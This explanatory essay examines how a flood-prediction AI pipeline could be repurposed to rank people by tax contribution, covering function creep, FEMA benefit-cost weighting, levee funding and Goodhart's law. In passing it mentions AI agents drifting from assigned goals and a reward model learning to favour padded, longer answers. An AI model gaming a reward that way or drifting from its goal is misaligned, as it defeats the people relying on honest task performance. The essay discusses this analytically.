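# How an AI tool built for flood prediction could come to rank people by their contribution

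## How could a flood tool come to rank people?

Flood forecasting estimates where water will rise, how high and how soon. Hydrologists traditionally use river models tuned to each river's past records, and over the past decade machine learning has come to do part of this work. Governments and aid organisations combine the forecasts with data on who lives in the path of the water and how badly they would fare, and use the result to decide whom to warn, evacuate, pay or protect first. A system that helps make these choices is built with an aim, usually a number to maximise or minimise.

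That aim can change when the owners give the tool another job. Suppose a regional government buys a flood tool to decide which districts to protect first. Some years later the government is short of money, and an official notices that the tool already holds figures for every district on residents, relief costs, taxes and public spending. The government sets the tool to rank districts, and later households, by how much they pay into public funds compared with how much they receive. It then uses the ranking to decide who gets protection first.

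This case is hypothetical, and no flood tool is known to have been used to rank people by their contribution. The parts of such a tool exist, though, and working systems show how they fit together.

### From rain to a list of people

A flood tool starts with a model of the hazard, which in disaster planning means the flood itself, including its depth and timing. Google runs a large public example. Hunt (2026) reports in *Ask a Scientist* that it covers 150 countries in which more than two billion people live, with warnings up to seven days ahead for river floods and up to 24 hours ahead for flash floods in cities.

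According to *Our Models*, Google Research's technical description of the system, the river model takes in a year of past weather for a river basin, the forecast for the next seven days, and fixed facts about the basin such as its soils and land cover. For each of the seven days, it gives a range of possible river flows and the probability of each. An inundation model then uses the flow to map which ground will be under water and how deep. Google trains this model on satellite images of past floods in which a classifier has marked every pixel wet or dry.

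The river model learns from the records of about 16,000 gauges, which measure a river's flow. Those records are its target variable, the outcome that a predictive model learns to predict. Training also needs an objective function, the quantity that a system is set to make as large or as small as possible. The river model's objective function is a loss, which training makes small. If a gauge measures a flow *q* to which the model gave the probability density *f(q)*, the loss is −log *f(q)*. The loss is small if the model rated that flow as likely and large if it rated it as nearly impossible.

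That formula includes no people, but the hazard model does use some data about them. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the river model, lists "anthropogenic basin attributes", meaning facts about human activity, among the inputs. The researchers average every input over the whole area that drains to the forecast point, which can range from 2 to more than 4 million square kilometres. The attributes come from the HydroATLAS database. One of its catalogues, HydroSHEDS's *LakeATLAS Catalog v10*, includes population, gross domestic product and the Human Development Index. Google provides its full list of attributes only on request, so the public description doesn't show whether they include a measure of wealth.

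Wealth also affects where the model has records to learn from. Nearing and colleagues found a strong correlation between a country's gross domestic product and the amount of river-flow data it makes public. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) describes a separate model for flash floods that uses building density as an input. It covers only areas with more than 100 people per square kilometre, because the news reports it learns from are more plentiful there. These differences can make forecasts better in some places than in others, but they don't single out households, and an average over a river basin cannot rank one neighbour above another.

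People enter the analysis directly at the next stage, when someone combines the flood map with data on exposure and vulnerability. Exposure means the people and property in the path of the water, and vulnerability means how badly they would be hurt. Analysts have long combined these data by hand, and software now does much of it. *Google Earth AI* (Efron and Barrington, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers a question about which people an approaching storm threatens most. The agent fetches the forecast of where hurricane-force winds will strike, looks up population statistics for the counties there, retrieves the county boundaries and intersects them with the wind zones. It then trains a small model on the spot, using county statistics and a general population data set, to identify the most vulnerable postal codes. Finally, it searches satellite images of one of those postal codes for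 critical infrastructure.

The last part is an allocation rule, which turns the joined data into a decision about who gets help, and in what order or above what threshold. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty, describes the rule it wrote for Kogi state in Nigeria in *How AI helped send cash just before floods hit in Nigeria* (2025). Staff analysed 41 wards and chose six using three criteria: floods had affected more than 1% of the population in the past five years, the ward appeared in Nigeria's national social registry, and its poverty rate was high. Within those wards, payments were due when the forecast showed that 20% of a community's area would flood. About 38,000 people signed up by phone, and staff confirmed that about 4,600 were eligible. Of these, 3,250 received $105 before the flood peaked in October 2024, and roughly 1,400 more received it just after.

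GiveDirectly acknowledges that its trigger releases cash by area, not by individual need. Some better-off residents of flooded wards received cash, while some poor people who had already moved to higher ground did not. The charity accepted this to get money out faster. Another organisation could have used the same forecast but chosen to pay by individual need, even if that took longer.

In the Kogi system, Google supplied the forecast. JBA Global Resilience, a group of hydrology specialists, drew the flood maps and worked out when the threshold had been crossed. GiveDirectly set the rule. The people who built the hazard model did not decide who the money was for, and that decision could have changed later without altering their model.

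### Three districts and five orders

An invented example shows how much hangs on the rule. A regional government can protect three districts, but only one after another, and it wants an order. Its tool holds these figures:

| | District A | District B | District C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of flood this season | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Residents | 4,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of residents who die if it floods | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
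| Damage if it floods | $40m | $150m | $60m |
| Relief cost per resident | $2,000 | $500 | $6,000 |
| Tax paid per resident per year | $3,000 | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| Public spending received per resident per year | $9,000 | $5,000 | $16,000 |

The probability row comes from the hazard model. Residents and property measure exposure, and the death rate measures vulnerability. The last two rows have little to do with floods, but a flood agency could still hold that data, for instance to judge which districts could pay for their own repairs.

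Assume for simplicity that protection, where the government provides it, prevents all the harm. If the aim is to save lives, the tool multiplies the probability of a flood by the number of residents and by the death rate. For A that is 0.30 × 4,000 × 0.005, or 6.0 expected deaths avoided. C comes to 4.0 and B to 0.6. If the aim is to save property, the tool multiplies probability by damage, and B moves from last place to first. Relief cost and the tax figures produce further orders:

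| What the tool ranks by | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths avoided | 6.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | A, C, B |
| Expected damage avoided | $12m | $30m | $15m | B, C, A |
| Relief cost per resident, highest first | $2,000 | $500 | $6,000 | C, A, B |
| Relief cost per resident, lowest first | $2,000 | $500 | $6,000 | B, A, C |
| Tax paid divided by spending received | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.25 | B, A, C |

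Each row shows a different objective function for the allocation rule, and all five use the same data. The river model's own objective function, the loss that compares its forecasts with the gauges, is the same in every row. Changing the allocation rule's objective therefore doesn't change the part of the system that most people would call the AI.

Relief cost per resident is what planners might call a resource-intensity score, an estimate of how much money, staff time or care a person or household will need. In the original job it is a proxy for need, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place. C's residents might be old, ill or a long way from a hospital, and $6,000 each is roughly what it would take to look after them. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, warn that confusing a measured quantity with the idea it represents can do lasting social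 harm. The flood tool has an especially simple version of this problem, because the same number is a fair proxy for two nearly opposite ideas, how much help a district needs and how much it costs to help.

The two readings of the score *s* differ by a minus sign. Ranking by the largest *s* sends help to C first, and ranking by the largest −*s* sends it to C last. The data, the predictions, the accuracy of the scores and, if a model supplied them, its target variable all stay the same. An auditor who compared predicted relief costs with actual ones would pass the tool in both jobs. Because the score can stay perfectly accurate while its use reverses, this problem differs from the one described by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its meaning once it is used as a target.

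An official could also include the minus sign without being callous. Suppose the relief budget is $1.5m. That would cover all 3,000 residents of B, but only 750 people in A or 250 in C. Someone who wants the money to reach as many people as possible will put the cheapest district first and can defend the choice in public. The trouble begins if people keep the order without the reasoning and come to treat C's place at the bottom as a fact about C.

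The last row of the table is a contribution metric, a measure of what a person or group is considered to give to the public. It produces the same order as relief cost read as a burden, but only because of the invented figures, and other figures could give two different orders. The ranking also depends on how the metric is calculated. If spending is subtracted from tax instead of dividing, the order per resident is still B, A, C. But if the same balances are added up over whole districts, A and C tie at a shortfall of $24m each, because A has twice as many residents as C and half the shortfall per resident. Few residents would ever hear of this choice of arithmetic, which determines whether C comes last.

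### What the new job reuses

The contribution ranking does not depend on flood risk. Suppose the rain over C intensifies and its flood probability doubles to 0.50. Expected deaths there rise from 4.0 to 8.0, and C overtakes A on the list meant to save lives, but the contribution list does not change.

The relief-cost rows also leave out the probability, but including it doesn't change the order. Expected relief cost per resident is $1,500 in C, $600 in A and $100 in B. Relief cost is at least a result of flooding, whereas tax paid and spending received are the same in wet years and dry ones.

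The government has reused the joined data, a table with a row for every district, and the allocation software, which sorts the rows, applies a budget and issues a list. If the rows are households, the same program ranks households. Redeployment means putting an existing system, or part of one, to a use other than the one it was built for. Here, only part of the system has been redeployed. The ranking doesn't use the flood predictions, but it relies on the expensive work of collecting and matching records about people, which the flood project had already done.

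Tan and colleagues call the general danger misapplication risk, which arises when a system works ideally but is used for a purpose its makers did not intend. Their example is a driver who treats a partly automated car as fully automated. They judge the risk by how well an organisation can prevent, detect and stop misuse. An organisation is less able to do this when it doesn't control the part being misused. A forecasting company could cut off a customer's access to its flood predictions, but this wouldn't stop a contribution ranking that doesn't use them.

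A general component can be used for many purposes. Efron and Barrington report that their population data set, which turns the character of each place into a string of numbers, can help to predict population density, tree cover and night-time lights, and that researchers at Oxford used it to improve forecasts of dengue fever in Brazil. In the storm example, the agent uses it to estimate vulnerability, but the steps they describe could be applied to other quantities. Given county figures on tax receipts, a similar model could estimate receipts by postal code, though it is unclear how accurately. Google already lists customers with quite different interests, including GiveDirectly, a charity that combines flood and population data to find people who need aid, and McGill and Partners, an insurance broker that uses hurricane predictions so that its clients can pay claims faster. Neither use ranks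 people by what they contribute, but both draw on the same set of tools.

The forecast is also disputed, which could make it easier to drop from the pipeline. Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment?*, re-examined the results of Nearing and colleagues. The earlier evaluation had counted a flood as correctly predicted if the modelled and observed rivers each crossed their own flood thresholds within two days of each other. Li and colleagues required the modelled river to cross the observed river's threshold on the same day as the observed river did, and they tested estimates for the current day. For floods of a size expected once in ten years, pooled across all the rivers, the model caught fewer than 6% of the real events, and only 7% of its alarms were correct. This is a severe test, particularly in requiring same-day timing on large, slow rivers, and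 Li and colleagues accept that thresholds taken from the model have legitimate uses. Google has also since released a newer version of the model. Still, the gap between the two evaluations is large enough to suggest caution about any single flood probability.

In the example, a modest error of that kind could change which district comes first. A stays ahead of C on expected deaths only while its flood probability is above 0.20, given C's figure of 0.25, so a forecast of 0.30 that should have been 0.18 would put the wrong district first. B's place is safer, because even a certain flood there would mean only 3 deaths. An official who has to defend the list in public may find the first two places changing from week to week, and may get complaints each time. The contribution ranking has nothing to do with the weather, so it changes only about once a year, when the tax office updates its records.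 By the ordinary standards of administration, it would look more dependable.

### Drift, or a decision?

Value drift is a growing gap between the aims a system's designers had and the aims it serves in use. People use the phrase for changes in the model, in the world and in what the owners want, which need different remedies.

A model changes when its makers retrain it or replace a component. Nearing and colleagues used 5,680 gauges, while Google trains its current version on nearly three times as many and adds weather forecasts from an AI model as input. These changes alter the model's outputs but not its aim, since its objective function is still a negative log-likelihood. It is more worrying when the aim shifts inside the system, as when an AI agent departs from its assigned goal while it works, which researchers call goal drift.

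The world can also change while a model stays the same. Google Research assumes that a river basin's fixed attributes do not change over time, and lists relaxing that assumption as future research, but cities spread and forests are cut down. Tan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on Swedish data that then has to cope with kangaroos in Australia. Suppose A, one of the three districts, builds shelters that cut its death rate from 0.5% to 0.1%. Its expected deaths fall to 1.2, so C should now come first. If nobody updates the table, the tool still ranks A first, and following the same rule no longer saves the most lives.

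In the hypothetical case, the owners' goal changes, while the model and the world can stay the same. The owners keep the software but choose a new quantity to rank by, and the software produces the ranking they asked for.

One may object that this is not drift, because drift happens without anyone choosing it, and a government that tells its software to rank people by tax paid has made a choice. Calling that choice drift makes a political decision sound like a technical fault and moves attention from the minister to the engineers. If the change happens in one step, this objection is right, and the remedy is to hold the person who made the choice to account.

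Changes to administrative systems often come in smaller pieces. Imagine that the regional government never decides to rank anyone by contribution. Over several years it approves four amendments to the flood rule, each on its own, each with a reason that sounds like good housekeeping:

| Amendment and reason | What the tool now ranks by | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: the original rule | Expected deaths avoided | 6.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | A, C, B |
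| Relief money should go further | Expected deaths avoided per $1m of relief | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.33 | A, B, C |
| Damage is easier to verify than death rates | Expected damage avoided per $1 of relief | 1.50 | 20.00 | 1.25 | B, A, C |
| Tax and spending records are more up to date | Flood probability × tax paid ÷ spending received | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | B, A, C |
| Planners need a list outside the flood season | Tax paid ÷ spending received | 0.33 | 3.0 | 0.25 | B, A, C |

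The relief figures here are district totals of $8m for A, $1.5m for B and $12m for C. Dividing by them is an ordinary way to measure what a budget buys, and it moves C, where help costs most, from second place to last. Counting damage instead of deaths then moves B to the top. The order stays the same when tax and spending replace damage and relief, and when the flood probability is removed. An official who checks each amendment by comparing the list before and after will therefore see changes while the tool is still about floods, but none from the two later amendments that make it stop being about floods.

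Scholars of technology and law call the wider pattern function creep, the spread of a system or data set to uses beyond its original purpose, often without a fresh decision to allow them. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". On this account, a change that looks like more of the same is a change of kind, and people who object to function creep are asking for the debate that never took place. The last two amendments fit the definition closely because they left the list unchanged, and a change to the list would have prompted questions.

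Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that calling a new use "creep" implies that the system had a settled purpose and that someone was in control of it until an exception occurred. In Kornweitz's view, algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed, and it is normal for their function to change. One of the examples is a system that controls entry to company grounds, which an employer can adapt to track attendance or check whether workers wear face masks.

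The flood tool supports about half of Kornweitz's description. Its sorting program and joined records could be used for nearly any purpose, and a buyer may well have paid for that flexibility. The river model is much harder to repurpose. It can estimate how much water will pass a given point, but no change of settings will make it grade a household. The description fits the general-purpose parts of a system better than the specialised ones, so how easily a tool can be repurposed depends on how much of its value lies in each.

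Kornweitz also describes a case in which a new use of data did harm before anyone had put it into practice. The United Nations World Food Programme, which kept biometric data on aid recipients, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence services. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the government because they might seem to be supplying American agencies with information. According to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data. Flood relief also depends on people trusting how their data will be used. In Kogi, people gave GiveDirectly their age, location, identity and bank details, hoping for a payment. If residents of a district like C suspected that the relief register might one day be used against them, some could stay off it, and the tool would then do its original job worse.

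The objection that redeployment is a decision still partly holds in the gradual version, because somebody decided to make each of the four amendments. At least the third should have been noticeable at the time. The first two use quantities that a flood planner needs anyway, but the third adds tax and public spending, which don't measure how much harm a flood would do. To approve it, somebody had to accept the reason that the records were more up to date.

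## How do governments already weigh communities when they fund flood protection?

Real flood programmes also use numbers that officials can change without changing the flood model. Some set how much a poor household's losses count relative to a rich household's, or how much a flood fifty years from now counts today. In the United States, many of these numbers are used in benefit-cost analysis, which compares the estimated damage a project would prevent with the project's cost.

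The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs federal disaster aid, helps states, tribes and towns pay for flood protection projects, such as buying out houses in the path of floods. According to *Benefit-Cost Analysis*, FEMA's guidance page for applicants, a project qualifies only if it is cost-effective, which means its benefit-cost ratio (estimated benefits divided by cost) must be at least 1.0.

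### How FEMA counted damage in poorer areas

Standard benefit-cost analysis treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. A common objection is that losing $10,000 hurts a family living on $30,000 a year more than a family living on $200,000. A distributional weight is an answer to that objection: a multiplier that counts a dollar of benefit for more when it goes to poorer people. FEMA's *Interim Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024) introduced one for floods and several other hazards:

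weight = (US median household income ÷ local median household income)^1.4

Where local income is half the national figure, the weight is 2^1.4, or about 2.6. FEMA rounds the weight to one decimal place and keeps it between 1 and 3.7. Its software multiplies the cost of replacing a building by the weight for the building's location.

FEMA's own illustration uses a house of 2,000 square feet that costs $100 per square foot to replace, or $200,000 in all. Protecting it costs $360,000, and for simplicity the only benefit is avoiding the loss of the house. National median income was $69,021. In an area at or above that level the weight is 1, the ratio is 0.6 and the project fails. In an area with a median income of $30,000, the income ratio is 2.3 and the weight is 2.3^1.4, or 3.2. The house now counts as $640,000, the ratio rises to 1.8 and the project qualifies. The river, the house and the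 cost of the work are the same in both places. (FEMA prints a weight of 2.2 for an area at $40,000, where its formula gives 2.1, but the ratio rounds to 1.2 either way.)

The exponent of 1.4 determines how steeply the weight rises as income falls. Economists estimate it from happiness surveys, from how much people pay to insure themselves and from how they trade present money for future money, so it has some basis in evidence. It is also a judgement about fairness. FEMA's *Distributional Weights Methodology Report* (2024), the revised version of November that year, describes it as a measure of how averse a society is to income inequality. Other exponents, put through the same rounding and limits, would give the same house these ratios:

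| Local median income | Exponent 0 (no weighting) | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.4 (FEMA) | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $69,021 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| $60,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| $50,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $40,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| $30,000 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With no weighting, the project fails in every area. With an exponent of 1, it passes only in the poorest area listed. FEMA's exponent adds the area at $40,000, and an exponent of 2 adds the area at $50,000. Expertise in hydrology can't determine which column is right.

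The formula could also be reversed to favor richer areas. With an exponent of −1.4, an area with twice the national median income would get a weight of 2.6, while FEMA's lower limit would hold poorer areas at 1. Neither FEMA report discusses this change, which would take only a minus sign, as with relief cost in the invented example of three districts.

### A pass mark or a ranking

FEMA also chose the upper and lower limits. Without the lower limit, an area with twice the national median income would have a weight of about 0.4, and some projects there would lose their eligibility. FEMA decided against this because it uses the ratio to decide which projects are eligible, not to rank the eligible ones. Making a poor area's project eligible therefore takes nothing from a richer area at that stage. It can still reduce the richer area's chance of funding later, since more projects then compete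 for the same money.

How an agency uses the ratio matters as much as its value. Suppose a project in a rich area has a ratio of 1.5, and the weight raises a project in a poor area from 0.6 to 1.8. If officials use the ratio as a pass mark, both projects qualify equally. If they rank projects by it, the poor area's project comes first. An agency could switch between these uses without recalculating the ratios. In a footnote to the November report, FEMA observes that academic research on these weights widely assumes that agencies rank projects by the ratio.

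The upper limit prevents extreme results. In the poorest census tract in the data, with a recorded median income of $2,514, the formula would give a weight of 103.3 and a ratio of 57.4. FEMA set the limit at 3.7 because about 95% of tracts fall at or below it. This limit is statistically convenient, but it gives all areas with a median income below about $27,000 the same weight, however poor they are.

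The weight applies to a whole area, so a prosperous family in a poor tract gets the full multiplier, while a poor family in a rich tract gets none. GiveDirectly accepted a similar trade-off when it gave out cash by flooded area in Nigeria. The choice of areas also affects who qualifies. In November 2024 FEMA moved from census tracts to smaller units called block groups, which match local incomes more closely but have less reliable data. Where the margin of error exceeds half of the income estimate, FEMA uses the figure for a larger area instead.

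FEMA weighted only the replacement cost of buildings. Its working group judged that many of the other standard values were already weighted in effect, because they are based on averages, and that the rest would be too complex to rework. Weighting only buildings limits how much the weights can raise a project's ratio. When the November report repeats the illustration with a project cost of $775,411 instead of $360,000, the $200,000 house has a ratio of 0.95 even at the maximum weight, which is below the pass mark. Most real projects have other benefits, such as preventing damage to furniture and avoiding the cost of housing people elsewhere, so the illustration understates their chances of passing.

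### The reversal of April 2025

FEMA's method followed Circular A-94, federal guidance on benefit-cost analysis that the White House budget office had revised in November 2023. On 8 April 2025 the office's director, Russell Vought, revoked that revision and restored the October 1992 version. He gave no reasons in the one-paragraph memo, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025).

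For flood projects, the immediate effect was on the discount rate, which sets how quickly a benefit loses value in the calculation the further away it lies. The rate went from 3.1% back to 7%. A benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years is worth *B* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* today, where *r* is the rate. Because the divisor compounds every year, the change hardly touches benefits that come soon and removes most of the value of distant ones:

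| Damage avoided | Value today at 3.1% | Value today at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| $1m once, in 50 years | $217,000 | $34,000 |
| $1m a year for 10 years | $8.5m | $7.0m |
| $1m a year for 50 years | $25.2m | $13.8m |

A levee that costs $20m and prevents $1m of damage a year for 50 years has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.26 at the lower rate and 0.69 at the higher one, so it would have qualified before the change but not after it. The higher rate reduces the value of the levee's benefits by 45%, but reduces the value of a ten-year project's benefits by only about 17%, so it favours short-lived projects.

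A high discount rate accounts for the return that money spent on a levee could have earned elsewhere. A government that ignores this return will pay for projects that leave the public poorer. But a high rate also gives very little weight to people who will live behind the levee in fifty years and have no say in the decision. Better flood forecasts cannot settle which rate to use, because the disagreement is about how much weight future benefits should get.

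FEMA (2025) announced in June that the 7% discount rate applied to all hazard mitigation projects it had not awarded by 8 April, including those planned around the lower rate. The change could cancel the effect of a distributional weight. If a project in a poor area had a weighted benefit-cost ratio of 1.8 at 3.1%, with its benefits spread evenly over 50 years, the ratio at 7% would be 0.98.

It is unclear whether FEMA also withdrew the weights, so an applicant from a poor town would have reason to check before relying on them. Vought revoked the guidance on which FEMA had based its formula, but he mentions neither FEMA nor distributional weights. FEMA wrote in its June bulletin that it was working to bring all aspects of its analysis into line with the restored guidance, which could include the weights, but it named only the discount rate. FEMA's *Resources to Support Benefit-Cost Analysis*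 still listed the interim weights report in September 2025. That is weak evidence that the weights remained in force, because it also still listed the superseded policy on the 3.1% rate. *Federal Hazard Mitigation* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites the 1992 circular and does not discuss the weights.

### What happens after the pass mark

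Because the ratio doesn't rank projects, FEMA awards points to choose among those that pass in its main competitive grant programme, Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026), FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending the programme, a federal judge ruled in December that the termination was unlawful, and FEMA reopened the programme in March 2026 with $1 billion for two years of grants. In the previous round, for 2023, communities asked for $5.4 billion and FEMA had $1 billion to give. With demand this high, the order of the eligible projects largely determines who gets protection.

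FEMA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities National Competition* (2026) gives the points for the new round:

| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| How ready the project is for construction | 30 |
| Local adoption and enforcement of building codes | 20 |
| How well the application describes the risk and its reduction | 20 |
| Applicant has never won before | 15 |
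| Plans for managing cost, schedule and staff | 10 |
| Small impoverished community | 5 |

FEMA considers the scores together with available funds and programme priorities, including geographic spread. Flood science affects the pass mark and the 20 points for risk reduction. Most of the remaining points reward the applicant's preparation, building codes and history with the programme. A poor applicant can fall behind on these even if its flood risk is severe, partly because engineering designs cost money. A project with a nearly complete design earns 30 points for readiness, while one with only a concept earns 5. Poverty can add at most 5 points, a fifth of that difference.

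The definition of poverty is also narrow. A community gets the 5 points only if it has no more than 3,000 people and an average income of at most 80% of the national figure. A poor neighbourhood in a large city does not qualify, although it might have received a high distributional weight under the 2024 method.

In a letter to FEMA, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) complained that the agency had cut the points for small impoverished communities from 40 to 5 and that the emphasis on "shovel-ready" projects favours places with more resources. The letter is partisan, and because it doesn't give the maximum score under the old system, the two numbers don't show how much the relative weight fell. But the current value of 5 appears in FEMA's own criteria, and the points for readiness favour places that can afford engineers.

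FEMA can also defend those points, because a project that is ready to build protects people sooner and the programme has been slow. According to the Congressional Research Service, by the end of March 2026 FEMA had committed only about half of the money it awarded in the first round, for 2020. The attempt to end the programme makes that figure hard to interpret, but speed is still a reasonable aim.

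### Does counting property favour the rich?

The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds many of the country's levees, has relied more directly on a measure of economic value. GAO's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2019) reviewed eight Corps flood studies completed between 2015 and 2017. In most of them, the Corps recommended the plan with the greatest net benefit, which is benefits minus costs.

The two measures can rank plans differently. Suppose a small levee costs $10m and prevents $30m of damage, while a large one costs $50m and prevents $80m. The small levee has the better ratio, 3.0 against 1.6, but the large one has the greater net benefit, $30m against $20m. A Corps planner who follows the usual practice would recommend the large one.

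The Corps analysed effects on wildlife, health and safety separately, and its guidance allowed it to depart from the plan with the greatest net benefit. In one study it recommended a levee three feet higher than that plan because the local sponsor wanted it. GAO found that in most of the analyses the Corps did not explain how the main limits of its models and data could affect the results. The eight studies are a small sample and too old to show what the Corps does now.

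Critics argue that this kind of accounting favours the rich. Two towns might each have 1,000 houses that would lose a fifth of their value in a flood. A levee would prevent $100m of damage in the town where houses are worth $500,000 each, and $30m in the town where they are worth $150,000. If each levee costs $50m, the first town shows a net benefit of $50m and the second a net loss of $20m, though the same number of families would be flooded. Applied across a country, this accounting would send levees to places with expensive property.

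The strength of the argument depends on how an agency values a building. FEMA's default of $100 per square foot gives two houses of the same size the same replacement cost, whatever the land under them would sell for. That removes part of the advantage of an expensive location, even before any weighting. Larger houses still count for more, and applicants may enter a different cost per square foot. GAO reports that communities with small populations often cannot reach FEMA's required threshold, which suggests that a poor rural area can be disadvantaged by both its poverty and its small population.

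Evidence from Corps-built levees complicates the critics' case. Bradt and Aldy (2025), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, compared sales of the same homes at different times. Homes protected by levees gained 3–4% in value. A levee can also push water towards land outside it, and homes in nearby areas lost 1–5%. Both the gains and the losses were larger relative to income for poorer households.

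Even when a levee's benefits are progressive, meaning that poorer households gain more relative to their income, those households can gain less in dollars. If a levee adds 3% to the value of a home, a household with an income of $40,000 and a home worth $150,000 gains $4,500, or 11% of a year's income. A household with an income of $160,000 and a home worth $500,000 gains $15,000, or 9%. A ministry would count the richer household's gain as larger if it added up dollars, but not if it measured gains as a share of income.

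In an earlier draft of the paper, Bradt and Aldy (2023) studied Corps levees built after 1990, so that they could observe sales before and after construction, and compared the change in protected areas with the change elsewhere. They estimated total gains of $862m inside the protected areas and total losses of $631m nearby, which is almost three-quarters of the gains. These totals are provisional, because the estimates changed between the two versions. For 30% of the projects, some of the losses fell in a different county from the one the levee protected, and a local government that helps to pay for a levee has little reason to count losses in another county.

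Bradt and Aldy measure who gained and lost around levees that the Corps built, but the critics are concerned with places that never got one, so these results do not refute the critics. A funding rule could leave out poor towns and still help poorer households most in the towns it covered. House prices are also an imperfect measure of safety. They reflect what buyers can pay, and a rise in prices benefits owners more clearly than tenants, who may face higher rents.

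The study weakens the simpler claim that levees mainly enrich the wealthy, but it also casts doubt on how much the benefit-cost formula determines which levees get built. In the 2023 draft, most projects with known construction costs cost more than they added to home values, even though the Corps is supposed to pursue projects whose benefits exceed their costs. Bradt and Aldy suggest that the Corps may overestimate benefits in advance, or that factors other than economics drive the decision to build. They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out some costs and benefits. Congress authorises and funds Corps levees project by project, which gives its members an interest in where the levees are built. Changing the formula might therefore have less effect than its critics hope.

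### Reserving a share or guaranteeing a minimum

A government can also protect poorer areas without putting a weight on each dollar of damage. England's flood funding rules, which took effect in April 2026, favour projects that offer good value for money but direct at least 20% of investment to the most deprived areas. This reserved share applies to the programme as a whole, whereas FEMA's formula changes the estimate of each project's benefits. The requirement has no effect if the most deprived areas would have received 25% anyway, but if they would have received 12%, officials must pass over some better-value projects elsewhere to reach 20%. Who benefits then depends largely on how the government defines deprivation and which projects it chooses within the reserved share.

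The Netherlands starts with a safety standard that gives everyone who lives behind a dike the same minimum level of protection. To apply a standard like this, an engineer estimates a person's yearly chance of dying in a flood, which is roughly the chance that the dike fails multiplied by the chance of death if it does. The calculation leaves out the value of the person's house and the number of neighbours, so a village cannot fall below the minimum because it is small or its houses are cheap. In the invented example, this measure would put District C first because its residents face the highest individual risk, even though more people would be expected to die in District A.

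Officials still have to choose the minimum level of protection, and the estimates of failure and death remain uncertain. Above that minimum, they can use benefit-cost analysis to decide where extra protection is worth the money. A government that promises everyone the same minimum has to accept that strengthening a long dike for a few hundred people may use money that would have prevented more deaths in a city.

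## Why does a measure that served one purpose fail at another?

Funding rules use numbers as proxies for things that are harder to measure, such as safety or need. People usually explain the failure of such proxies with Goodhart's law, which began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law has since been stretched to cover several problems with different causes. Better data would reduce the problems caused by poor measurement, but it could worsen a different kind of problem, in which a flood score is read as a judgement of what people are worth.

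### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a goal and its proxy can diverge when someone optimises the proxy. The paper doesn't discuss flood relief, so the flood examples here are invented.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. An inspector's estimate of flood damage combines the real damage with some error. The highest estimates tend to combine heavy damage with an error that inflates it, so the real damage to those households is lower on average than estimated. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, because every inexact measure has it.

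Extremal Goodhart occurs when choosing the highest scores selects cases where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Suppose an agency learns from shallow floods that each metre of water adds $50,000 to a repair bill, and then sends money first to the houses under the deepest water. If a typical house is a total loss at two metres and costs $100,000 to replace, a house under four metres costs no more, but the agency's formula, which worked for shallow floods, estimates $200,000. Faulty instruments can have a similar effect. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low above the speed they can tolerate, which distorts the relationship between measured wind and damage in the worst storms.

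In causal Goodhart, the official's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Relief cost per resident was highest in District C of the invented example, where a flood would also kill the largest share of residents. A government that wanted to reduce harm might try to lower that cost by capping relief at $3,000 per resident. C's figure would halve, but the cap wouldn't protect any homes from flooding. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be long, so a model that grades answers may learn to reward length, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

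Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. If protection goes to the districts with the highest relief costs, local officials have a reason to record ordinary road repairs as flood relief. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a story, which they treat as possibly untrue, in which British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

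Using the flood tool for ranking would reverse this incentive. Once low costs and high tax receipts put a district first, its officials gain by recording less relief than people need, or by discouraging expensive residents from registering. Recorded relief costs would be too high before the change and too low after it, so an analyst who combined records from both periods might conclude that need had fallen.

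### How noise shrinks a high score

A short calculation shows how much of a high score is noise. Suppose a tool gives each household a score *P* for how much help it needs, and the score is the household's true need *V* plus some noise:

P = V + noise

Assume that the two parts of the score, true need and noise, are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero. A positive score then indicates above-average need. Let *a* be the variance, a measure of spread, of true need and *b* the variance of the noise.

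If a household has a score of *p* and a true need of *v*, the noise must be *p* − *v*. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−v² ÷ 2a) × exp(−(p − v)² ÷ 2b)

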